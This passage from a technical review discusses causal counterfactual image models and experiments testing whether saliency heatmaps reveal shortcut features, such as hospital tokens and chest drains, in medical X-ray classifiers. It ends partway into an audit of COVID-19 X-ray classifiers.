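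Even a hospital token can be an effect of the disease. In the site graph of the previous section, the hospital was a confounder, but in practice the illness often determines which hospital a patient attends, since doctors refer the sickest patients to specialist centres. The arrow then runs from the disease to the hospital, and from the hospital to its token.

The definition therefore has to specify the causal path from the disease to the image feature. Disease evidence is a feature that the disease produces by changing the patient's body, which the scanner then records. A path that runs through someone's decision to treat, refer or position the patient does not make a feature disease evidence.

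| Feature | Path that links it to the disease | Disease evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Air around a collapsed lung | disease → anatomy → image | yes |
| Chest drain | disease → clinician's decision → drain → image | no, treatment trace |
| X-ray taken from the front | disease → patient cannot stand → technician's choice → image | no |
| Hospital token | disease → referral → hospital → image | no |
| Signs of old age | disease ← age → anatomy → image | no |

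The distinction matters because decisions vary between hospitals and take time, so an untreated patient's image shows the air but not the drain. Some cases are borderline, such as muscle loss after weeks in bed, which arises partly through the body and partly through a decision to keep the patient in bed.

This definition only works if the graph is detailed enough. Castro and colleagues note that whether an effect counts as direct depends on the level of detail, and that one arrow can stand for a whole chain of causes. For example, a single arrow from pneumothorax to image combines the effects of the air and the drain.

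A causal model with a separate variable for treatment can separate the effects of disease and treatment on an image. Let X(d, t) be a patient's image with disease status d and treatment t, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain, the total effect of the disease is X(1, 1) − X(0, 0), which contains both the air around the lung and the drain. Holding treatment fixed gives X(1, 1) − X(0, 1), which contains the air but not the drain. This is a direct effect of the disease, and the part that passes through treatment is an indirect effect. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calculates direct and indirect effects for whole images, although the intermediate variable in its model is a learned code inside an image generator, not a medical treatment.

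### Abduction, action and prediction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described three steps for calculating a counterfactual from a structural causal model. Suppose that the amount of opacity in an X-ray follows the equation

opacity = 2D + 0.03 × age + U,

where D is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and U is the noise term, with an average of zero. A 60-year-old patient with the disease has an opacity of 4.3.

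Abduction means inferring the noise from what was observed. The disease contributes 2 and age contributes 1.8, so U = 4.3 − 3.8 = 0.5. This patient's lungs look somewhat more opaque than disease and age alone would predict, perhaps because of an old scar.

Action changes the cause in question. Here it sets D to 0 and leaves age alone.

The prediction step runs the equation again with the same noise, giving 0 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, the opacity this patient would have had without the disease. Without the abduction step, which supplies the patient's own U of 0.5, the calculation would give 1.8, the average for healthy 60-year-olds.

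The edit that flips a classifier with the least change can be quite different. Suppose the patient's hospital puts a token on every X-ray, regardless of illness, and a classifier calculates

log-odds of disease = 0.5 × opacity + 3 × token − 3,

where token is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Flipping the diagnosis through the opacity alone would require lowering it by more than 4.3. Removing the token is enough by itself.

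| Version of the image | Opacity | Token | Log-odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 | present | 2.15 | 90% |
| Classifier counterfactual | 4.3 | absent | −0.85 | 30% |
| Patient counterfactual without the disease | 2.3 | present | 1.15 | 76% |

The classifier counterfactual reveals the shortcut but not how the disease looks. The patient counterfactual shows what the disease did to the lung, and the classifier still gives this healthy version a 76% probability of disease. Comparing the two is more useful than either alone because it shows that the classifier bases its diagnosis on a different feature from the one the disease changed.

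*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* points out that researchers could in theory test a classifier counterfactual by making the suggested change to the real object and seeing whether its true class changes. Removing a token from an X-ray cassette, for example, would not change whether the patient has the disease. But the experiment is usually impossible for changes inside the body, since researchers cannot reshape a patient's organs to match an edited image.

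### Learning the equations from images

Nobody can write down an equation for every pixel of an X-ray. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) take the causal graph as given and train neural networks to learn the equations by maximizing the likelihood of the observed data.

For single numbers, such as brain volume, they use normalising flows. These networks turn random noise into a value of the variable and can also run in reverse, so abduction is exact, as in the worked example. Running such a network on whole images takes a lot of computation, so they use a variational autoencoder instead. Its encoder compresses the image into a short code z, and its decoder reconstructs the image from z and the image's known causes. The code and the fine detail that the decoder misses together play the role of U. In their experiments,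 the counterfactual image is

x̃ = x + [μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes)],

where x is the original image and μ is the decoder's reconstruction. Because the formula only adds a difference to the original, details such as the folds of a patient's brain survive the change.

The team first tested the method on handwritten digits, for which they had chosen the true equations, so they could calculate exactly how a digit should look after its stroke became thicker. Thicker strokes also made a digit brighter. With the correct graph, the model's pixels were off by 17.6 on average. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness was off by 31.8, because it thickened the strokes but did not brighten them. A model in which neither thickness nor brightness affected the image was off by 41.6.

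Ordinary measures of fit would not have revealed this ranking. The model without the arrow reconstructed unaltered digits slightly better than the correct one (errors of 4.26 and 4.43). The correct model predicted brightness better, which shows that thickness and brightness are related. But a model with the arrow reversed could fit that relationship equally well, and it would wrongly predict that thickening the stroke leaves brightness unchanged.

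Pawlowski and colleagues then applied the method to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a graph that linked age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Increasing a person's age in the model enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, which is medically plausible. But they had no true counterfactual scans to compare with, and they stress that any conclusion depends on the assumed model being correct.

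De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a larger autoencoder with codes at several levels, which produced sharper images, and also applied it to MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. In their graph, age influences whether a patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and age, sex, race and the effusion all influence the image. The graph has no variable for treatment, hospital or scanner. Since doctors sometimes drain effusions through a tube, removing the effusion in a counterfactual image could also remove the tube. Under the path-based definition, the difference between the two images would then include a trace of treatment as well as evidence of disease.

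### Scoring counterfactuals without the true image

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned three mathematical properties of counterfactuals into scores that do not require the true image.

Composition means that setting a cause to the value it already has changes nothing. The composition score is the distance between the original image and the model's output after one or more such interventions.

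Effectiveness means that a change to a cause shows up in the new image. For example, if the model sets the disease to absent, a separate predictor should detect no disease in that image.

Reversibility means that undoing a change restores the original. In the worked example, the opacity goes from 4.3 to 2.3 and back to 4.3. This property applies only if the true equation can run in reverse, which is hard to establish for real images.

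Composition, reversibility and effectiveness hold in every structural causal model, including models with the wrong graph. Suppose a generator treats a hospital token as part of the disease and erases it whenever it removes the disease. It can still score perfectly on composition, because an empty change leaves the token alone, and on reversibility, because restoring the disease restores the token. If the predictor that measures effectiveness also relies on the token, erasing it will raise that score too. Monteiro and colleagues warn that these predictors can learn shortcuts when causes are confounded. A generator needs good scores on all three properties, but they do not show that it has separated the disease from its correlates.

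### Attribute amplification

Early deep structural causal models often had poor effectiveness. If the code z is computed from an image of a diseased lung, it may already contain the opacity, so the decoder can reproduce the opacity even after the disease input changes to "absent". De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this with counterfactual fine-tuning, an extra training stage in which predictors estimate each cause from the generated image and the generator is adjusted until the estimates match the intended values. After this stage, the AUC for recognising the newly assigned sex in brain scans rose by 0.17 to 0.99.

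In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found that the extra training has a side effect on generated chest X-rays. Their graph has no arrow between sex and pleural effusion, so changing a patient's sex should not change signs of the effusion. But a predictor detected the effusion with an AUC of 0.942 on real images and 0.978 on images where the generator was set to change only the sex. The AUC was higher because the generator had made sick patients look sicker and healthy patients look healthier.

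They traced the problem to the training targets. For example, the real X-ray of a patient with a mild effusion might get a disease probability of 0.65. When the generator changes the patient's race, fine-tuning rewards it for making every attribute easy to recognise, so it also pushes the disease probability towards 1. Their remedy is to use the original probability, here 0.65, as the target for any attribute that should not change. With these soft targets, changing the sex raised the disease AUC by only 0.003, compared with 0.036 before.

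Amplification could mislead an audit. If researchers change the sex in an X-ray and a classifier's disease probability rises, they may conclude that the classifier uses sex, when it may only be responding to the exaggerated effusion.

The team also trained predictors on generated images alone and tested them on real ones. With soft targets, a predictor trained on disease counterfactuals reached an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.942 for one trained on real images. The generated images therefore still differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier's performance.

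A related problem affects newer generators based on diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. Running the process in reverse turns a real image into a noise pattern that serves as U. To make a change take effect, developers often use a guidance weight ω, which favours images according to

p(image) × p(attributes | image)^ω.

With ω = 3, an image that fits the requested attributes twice as well as another gets an extra factor of 8 instead of 2. But the requested attributes include those that should stay the same, so guidance exaggerates them as well. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives separate weights to the attributes that the change affects and those it does not. It reports fewer unwanted changes in both natural and medical images, but the method takes the causal graph as given.

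Some changes involve a single structure, such as the area of the left lung. Xia, Sinclair and colleagues found that guidance from a classifier or similar predictor is not enough to make these changes well and can alter the rest of the image. This is a serious weakness for shortcut research, which aims to change one feature and keep everything else fixed.

### What the data cannot settle

A better image generator cannot compensate for a wrong causal graph. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) questions whether images alone contain enough information to identify causal links, and recommends combining them with medical knowledge. That knowledge is easy to obtain for a drain or a token but not for an ambiguous texture. Causal models therefore help least with ambiguous textures, which are also the hardest features to interpret in heatmaps.

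The models also assume that researchers have measured every confounder. Suppose that smoking adds 1 to the opacity in the worked example, and that 80% of ill patients smoke compared with 30% of healthy ones, at every age. If the dataset does not record smoking, the fitted effect of the disease will be 2.5 instead of 2, because it includes the effect of the difference in smoking. The patient's counterfactual opacity will then be 1.8 instead of 2.3, and the image of "what the disease did" will include some of the damage from smoking. The method of Pawlowski and colleagues assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders and needs every variable in the graph to be recorded.

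Even a correct causal graph with no confounding may not determine whether an ill patient's opacity would have been there without the disease. In the earlier example, the opacity appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Perhaps 20% of people would have an opacity whether or not they were ill, and another 60% only if ill. Then 20 of every 80 ill patients with an opacity, or 25%, would have had it anyway. But perhaps 80% of people would have it only if ill and the other 20% only if healthy, in which case none of the ill patients with an opacity would have had it anyway. The second possibility is medically odd, but both produce the same frequencies, so even an experiment that assigned the disease at random could not distinguish them.

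This is the problem of identifiability. The equation in the worked example avoids it by assuming that the disease adds 2 to everyone's opacity. Flexible neural networks make no such assumption, and Monteiro and colleagues state that identifying the true counterfactual with them is impossible in the general case. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) addresses the problem with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible overall. For a single number such as opacity, the usual form of optimal transport amounts to assuming that patients keep their rank, so that the most opaque lungs among the ill would also have been the most opaque among the healthy.

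The training data must also contain the relevant combinations of causes. To learn what an inflated lung with a drain looks like, a generator needs images of one, for instance from patients whose lung has already re-expanded. Monteiro and colleagues suggest resampling the training data so that the causes become independent of each other, but this works only if every combination occurs in the data.

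Several scans of the same patient allow a partial check. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a brain scan from a few years later as an approximate counterfactual for age. An X-ray from before an illness could similarly serve as an approximate counterfactual for the illness, although the patient's position and the scanner may also have changed.

### Concepts as mediators

Researchers can also apply causal models to the inside of a classifier, where they can intervene as often as they like. *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of a change in the diagnosis passes through a concept that radiologists use, such as the outline of the heart. It treats the image as the cause, the classifier's output as the effect, and the concept as a mediator, a variable on the path between them.

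They used MIMIC-CXR, with 473,000 X-rays and 206,000 radiology reports. Software extracted findings from the reports, which spared them from labelling concepts by hand. For each finding, a regression selected a small set of units inside the classifier whose activity predicted it. An image generator then altered the X-rays until the classifier changed its diagnosis. Finally, the team gave the concept's units the values they had for the altered image, kept all other units at their original values, and ran the rest of the network. The concept's indirect effect is

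average of (output with the concept's units changed ÷ original output) − 1.

This improves on merely finding a concept in the network, because a network can contain information about a concept without using it. In practice, the ranking changed little from the concept score of Kim and colleagues, which gave the same ten highest-ranked concepts for each of the three diagnoses studied, but in a different order. The highest-ranked concepts also matched the signs that clinicians associate with each diagnosis.

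The result depends on how the generator alters the image. In the invented marker example, removing the marker from an X-ray with both features lowers the probability from 98.7% to 17.4%, so the marker's indirect effect is 0.174/0.987 − 1, or about −0.82. The opacity's indirect effect is zero because the edit did not change it, even though the classifier uses it. The result also depends on the choice of concepts. Radiologists rarely mention hospital tokens in their reports, so a list of concepts drawn from reports would probably miss them.

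Newer work builds causal structure into the classifier itself. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a model that predicts 11 concepts, then uses a graph connecting concepts to diseases to rank them by their contribution to the diagnosis. Its top few concepts included more of the correct ones than when a comparison model ranked concepts by how likely they were to be present. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses mediation as a training objective, so that the concepts a network activates are those that cause its output. A chest drain could still satisfy this objective, because it concerns how a concept affects the output, not how disease leads to a drain.

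## Experiments that test heatmaps against a known answer

To measure how often heatmaps fail on the networks people actually train, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they know. They can make such a classifier by adding a mark to the training images of one class and confirming that the network has learned to use it. Then they can check whether its heatmaps highlight the mark and whether they differ from those of a network that ignores it.

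### A tag, a stripe and a blur in bone X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) begin with the case of an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told the engineer that the network relies on a hospital tag.

The team trained networks to sort 12,282 X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development and 5,778 knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis. A third task used photographs of dog breeds. In each case they added one of three marks to the images of a single class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty class. The marks were a tag with the hospital letters MGH, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but may well miss the blur.

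A network trained on images that contain a mark may not use the mark, so the team calculated a spurious score. They took images without the mark that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. If the network reclassifies 90 out of 100 such hand X-rays as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The team counted a network as reliant on the mark if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class. The spurious score establishes that the network uses the mark without relying on any heatmap.

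They then tested four heatmap methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers. They compared pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and more than 0.75 as high.

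The known-signal measure compares the reliant network's heatmap of a marked image with an ideal heatmap that colours only the mark. A high value means the method shows the shortcut to someone who knows where to look.

The cause-for-concern measure compares the reliant network's heatmaps with those of a normal network on images without the mark. This represents the situation of an engineer who does not know about the mark and sees only ordinary images. If the value is high, the reliant network's heatmaps look normal, so nothing would alert the engineer.

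The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for marked images. A high value means a normal network could look as if it relied on the mark. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

For the tag in hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues report these similarities:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
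| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods colour the tag whether or not the network uses it. The gap between the first and last rows roughly measures how much the colour depends on the network's reliance on the tag. The gap is only 0.09 for the input gradient, and the largest is 0.21, for integrated gradients. On knee X-rays, the gap for SmoothGrad shrinks to 0.01. For the dog photographs, the input gradient resembled the ideal heatmap more closely when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

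The blur was harder to find. In hand X-rays, the known-signal values were between 0.13 and 0.21, so the heatmaps would hardly help even an engineer who already suspected a blur.

The team also tried the concept scores of Kim and colleagues. These detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but they missed the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. The team considered software that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried.

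### How to read the similarity scores

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a shortcut the engineer does not know about, but most of their cause-for-concern values fit this conclusion poorly. For three of the four methods, the values are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the team's own rule of thumb. With these three methods, the reliant network's heatmaps of ordinary images therefore looked quite different from the normal network's, which by this measure should have alerted the engineer. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly supports the conclusion.

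The conclusion may still be right, because a difference between two heatmaps does not show what caused it. The electrocardiogram study found that networks that differ only in their random starting point can also produce different heatmaps. Interpreting a value of 0.37 would require knowing how similar the heatmaps of two normal networks are. The engineer also has only one network and no normal version to compare it with. In the team's user study, participants who had not heard about the mark did not conclusively reject the reliant network.

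Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measures. They used a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, with a planted stripe. They drew ideal heatmaps by hand, rather than calculating them from a network, and made others from pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but the noise scored 0.965. Both scored at least 0.99 on the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures.

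The formula for SSIM shows how noise can score so well. For two image patches with the same average brightness, it reduces to

SSIM = (2σₓᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C),

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the patches, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, C is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of about zero. If their standard deviations are 0.1, they score 0.0009/0.0209, or 0.04. If the noise is fainter, with standard deviations of 0.01, they score 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82, although they are just as unrelated. This may be why noise scored 0.965 here, while Adebayo's team had measured less than 0.001 for random images. A fixed rule of thumb is therefore unsafe, and differences between values from the same task are more informative than the values themselves.

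In a different test, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from a single heatmap which group its network belonged to. They measured this classifier's accuracy on networks it had not seen, where 0.5 means the heatmaps contain no usable information about the shortcut. With integrated gradients, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for flat shapes and at least 0.98 for computer-generated scenes of solid objects. In those scenes, accuracy was nearly as high for images that neither contained the shortcut mark nor belonged to the marked class, even though a person can see nothing unusual in their heatmaps.

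This could reconcile the low cause-for-concern values with the negative conclusion. Heatmaps of ordinary images can carry traces of a shortcut that people cannot recognise. These traces are of little immediate use to engineers, though, because the classifier that detects them learned to do so from 70 networks with the same shortcut and 70 without it. The test has also been run only on toy images, which vary far less than X-rays.

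### Tags, lines and occlusions in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They added marks that imitate real faults: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those caused by foreign material in the scanner, and a slanted occlusion across the bottom of the image. Depending on the experiment, the mark appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with cardiomegaly, and never in the others. The test images had the same proportion, and the AUC, the usual performance measure, rose with it to almost 1 at 100%, so it did not reveal that the classifiers relied on the mark.

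The team scored explanations in two ways. One is confounder sensitivity, the share of the mark's pixels that are among the 10% of image pixels with the highest attribution. For example, if the mark covers 400 pixels of a 100,000-pixel image and 300 of them are among the top 10,000, the sensitivity is 0.75. Random attribution scores would give about 0.1. The measure does not penalise high attribution outside the mark, since the classifier may also be using the heart.

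Normalised cross-correlation compares the heatmaps of the same image with and without the mark. It multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel and scales the total so that identical patterns give 1 and unrelated patterns give about 0. If adding the mark changes the diagnosis, the explanation should change too, so a low value is good.

For both measures, the team used only images whose predicted label flipped when they added the mark, up to 100 per test. This guarantees that the mark influenced each prediction.

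They applied five methods to a standard network: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP that scores patches instead of pixels, and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Attri-Net uses a counterfactual image generator to produce a map for each disease, then applies logistic regression to these maps to make its diagnosis. The maps are therefore part of the decision process, whereas the other five methods explain the decision afterwards.

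SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well with tags, which are small enough to fit inside a patch, but struggled with the lines, which were a different size and shape. Attri-Net was the only method that showed the lines in a form people could recognise. Its maps also coloured signs of an enlarged heart, while SHAP tended to colour only the mark. The two explanations could both be right, because they describe different classifiers and Attri-Net may have used the heart more. Because Attri-Net explains only its own classifier, it can't be used to inspect a network that a hospital already has.

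Guided backpropagation performed poorly. Its sensitivity was similar whether or not the classifier had seen the mark in training.

### Why the two studies disagree

Sun's team recommends SHAP for finding shortcuts in existing networks, while Adebayo's team considers heatmaps ineffective. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do.

Sun and colleagues measured attribution to a mark whose position they knew, in images where they had confirmed that the mark changed the diagnosis. Their test resembles the known-signal condition in the earlier study, where the methods also found visible marks. Adebayo and colleagues' negative conclusion applies to an engineer who does not know what to look for. Anyone who can select images whose diagnosis flips when a mark appears has already shown that the classifier uses the mark, so they do not need a heatmap to discover it.

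The two studies also tested mostly different methods. Only guided backpropagation appears in both, and its results agree. In hand X-rays it had the highest known-signal value but also the highest false-alarm value, as one would expect from a method that colours conspicuous marks regardless of the network. The earlier study did not test SHAP or Attri-Net, so it is not evidence that they fail. Neither study examined whether their maps of unmarked images would alert someone to a shortcut.

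Sun and colleagues may also be wrong to expect a good method to have a sensitivity of zero in the 0% condition. They expect this because the classifier never saw the mark in training, but if they selected images by the same flip rule, the mark changed the diagnosis in these images and a faithful heatmap should colour it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, also supports this reading. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, so here too they knew which feature to look for. The network trained on these images could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The heatmaps, which included LIME and a version of SHAP, emphasised the background. Their similarity to the expected answer was 0.78 to 0.98 under a lenient definition, but no higher than 0.70 under a strict one that gave all importance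 to the background.

A heatmap can support an existing suspicion that a network relies on a visible mark. The engineer should use images that contain the mark and compute heatmaps for the class associated with it. They should also compare these heatmaps with those from a network known to ignore the mark, because otherwise the colour may reflect only how conspicuous the mark is.

### Randomising the network

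Researchers can look for this weakness without planting anything. In a randomisation check, they replace a network's trained weights with random ones, usually starting at the last layer, and calculate the heatmap again. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. An edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any network, would fail this check.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, guided backpropagation and several related methods failed a test because their heatmaps hardly responded to the weights in a network's higher layers, which combine simple patterns into objects.

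Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, both a trained and a random network may produce a heatmap of the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. The similarity then comes from the image, not from a fault in the method. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks, and on the paired photographs it highlighted the one that determined the label.

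Their objection weakens the case for rejecting a method because of one failed check, but it does not make passing the check stronger evidence for the method. A heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still highlight a tag that the network ignores.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test of false alarms is by Clark and colleagues, who trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half the images of each class in another, and on no images in a third. The network trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

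The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. In images with a watermark, the watermark's pixels received about twice the average importance, whichever set the network had learned from. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its relative importance, while whether it was informative explained at most 3%. An edge detector produced similar pictures.

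The team then reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The image was the same and the networks performed about as well, but several methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. For integrated gradients, the baseline may explain this. If the baseline is zero, a bright pixel is far from it on the original scale but almost equal to it on the reversed one.

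Some of the highlighting of watermarks in the heatmaps was justified, because watermarks did affect the output of networks trained without them. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared. The networks trained with equal numbers of watermarks in each class provide a fairer test. Their AUC was about 0.89 with or without watermarks, yet the watermark still stood out in their heatmaps. Such a network may use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, rather than as a shortcut.

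This experiment strengthens the false-alarm finding in hand and knee X-rays. It does not overturn the result for SHAP in chest X-rays, because the five methods it tested did not include the patch-based version of SHAP. It also left out Grad-CAM and LIME, and it used ordinary photographs and only one type of network. Even so, it gives a reason to be careful with medical benchmarks that use artificial lesions, because if the lesions stand out from their surroundings, a method can score well by highlighting whatever is conspicuous.

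*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment that planted a patch in small photographs of everyday objects. As more training images contained the patch, a larger share of the strongest attribution fell inside it. The method links a prediction to the pixels of influential training images, so it is not directly comparable with the methods in the watermark experiment. The test images also contained the patch, so this was again a known-signal test.

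*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* adds a network for comparison, which the engineer in the 2022 study lacked. The method uses three networks: the classifier under examination, one that learns the same diagnosis from data balanced by a trait such as sex, and one that predicts the trait itself. The researchers divide every heatmap into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and combine the rankings across all test images. If the examined classifier's ranking is closer to the trait predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the classifier may be relying on signs of the trait.

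In chest X-rays and brain scans, the resulting correlations followed the strength of the association between sex and diagnosis in the training data and were stable across repeated training runs. The method uses averages over a whole dataset, so nobody has to recognise the shortcut in a single heatmap, but somebody still has to suspect the trait and have labels for it. Two networks can also rank the same regions highly for different reasons. For instance, the area around the heart might help one network recognise sex and another recognise disease.

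### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

For real diseases, researchers usually know where the abnormality is but not which features the classifier uses. They can ask radiologists to outline the abnormality and then measure whether the heatmap falls inside the outline. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) did this with a public benchmark of 520 findings in Stanford X-rays. Some radiologists had outlined the findings, and others had marked the most representative point of each one.

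The radiologists' point fell inside the outline for 88.8% of the findings. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside it for 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Heatmaps were also less accurate than radiologists in earlier results from the same benchmark.

When a heatmap misses the disease, the classifier may be using a token outside the lungs, which the heatmap shows correctly, or it may be using the disease while the heatmap points to the wrong place. The score is the same in both cases. People who judge heatmaps by eye face a similar problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a user may call a heatmap bad because it correctly shows a shortcut the user did not expect.

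A hit is also ambiguous, because a chest drain often lies close to the air it is meant to remove. An accurate heatmap of a classifier that detects drains can therefore fall inside the outline of a pneumothorax. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes this more likely. In the convolutional network that Chapagai's team used, each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels, enough to contain parts of both the drain and the air.

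Some organs are also easy for a heatmap to hit. The heart is in roughly the same place in most chest X-rays, so a heatmap that always peaked there would do well whatever the classifier had learned. For enlarged hearts in the NIH images, the convolutional network's heatmap hit the marked area 96.4% of the time. For pleural thickening, a change in the lining around the lungs, the hit rate was only 5.3% in images from two hospitals in Hanoi.

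Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct diagnosis. They measured how concentrated the attribution was in the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image area. If the chest occupies half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, the ratio is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false positive findings.

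They then used the AUC to measure how well this concentration separated true positives from false ones. They compared it with the same network's confidence, meaning how far its output was from the decision threshold.

| Source of the X-rays | Concentration in the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the network was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

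At the first two sources, the heatmap detected errors no better than guessing, and at all three it did worse than confidence. Combining it with confidence did not help. At NIH, errors were slightly more common when the heatmap was concentrated, so a rule fitted there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was a sign of a correct prediction, so the rule made error detection worse. Both networks had passed the randomisation check, because their heatmaps changed almost completely when the team randomised the final layer.

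These figures concern wrong diagnoses, which are not the same as shortcuts. A classifier can mistake a scar for a tumour while relying on the lung itself, and a classifier that relies on drains will often be right. The NIH labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports, so some of the apparent false positives were probably real findings. But in the two external sources, where several radiologists had agreed on the labels, the heatmaps of wrong findings also usually looked as plausible as those of correct ones.

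## Audits of existing classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions

Researchers who plant a mark know what to look for, but shortcuts in ordinary medical datasets arise by accident. An auditor therefore has to find features that a classifier might be using and then test whether its output depends on them. A group at the University of Washington did both in two audits, one of COVID-19 classifiers in 2020 and one of skin cancer classifiers in 2023. The classifiers are now old, but few later studies have combined so many kinds of evidence about the same networks.

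### COVID-19 images from two different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with almost no errors. In 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined the sources of these images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Typically, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of figures from scientific articles and websites, and those of other patients came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of the marker tokens, therefore predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly.

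The team built a dataset of this kind from 112,120 NIH X-rays and 408 GitHub-COVID X-rays, 312 of them positive for COVID-19. Ranking these X-rays by source alone would give an AUC of 0.9996 for detecting COVID-19.

In a second dataset, the 96,270 negative X-rays came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period. This dataset had looked fairer because all its images came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

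The team trained a common type of convolutional network five times on each dataset. The average AUCs were:

| Training images | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |

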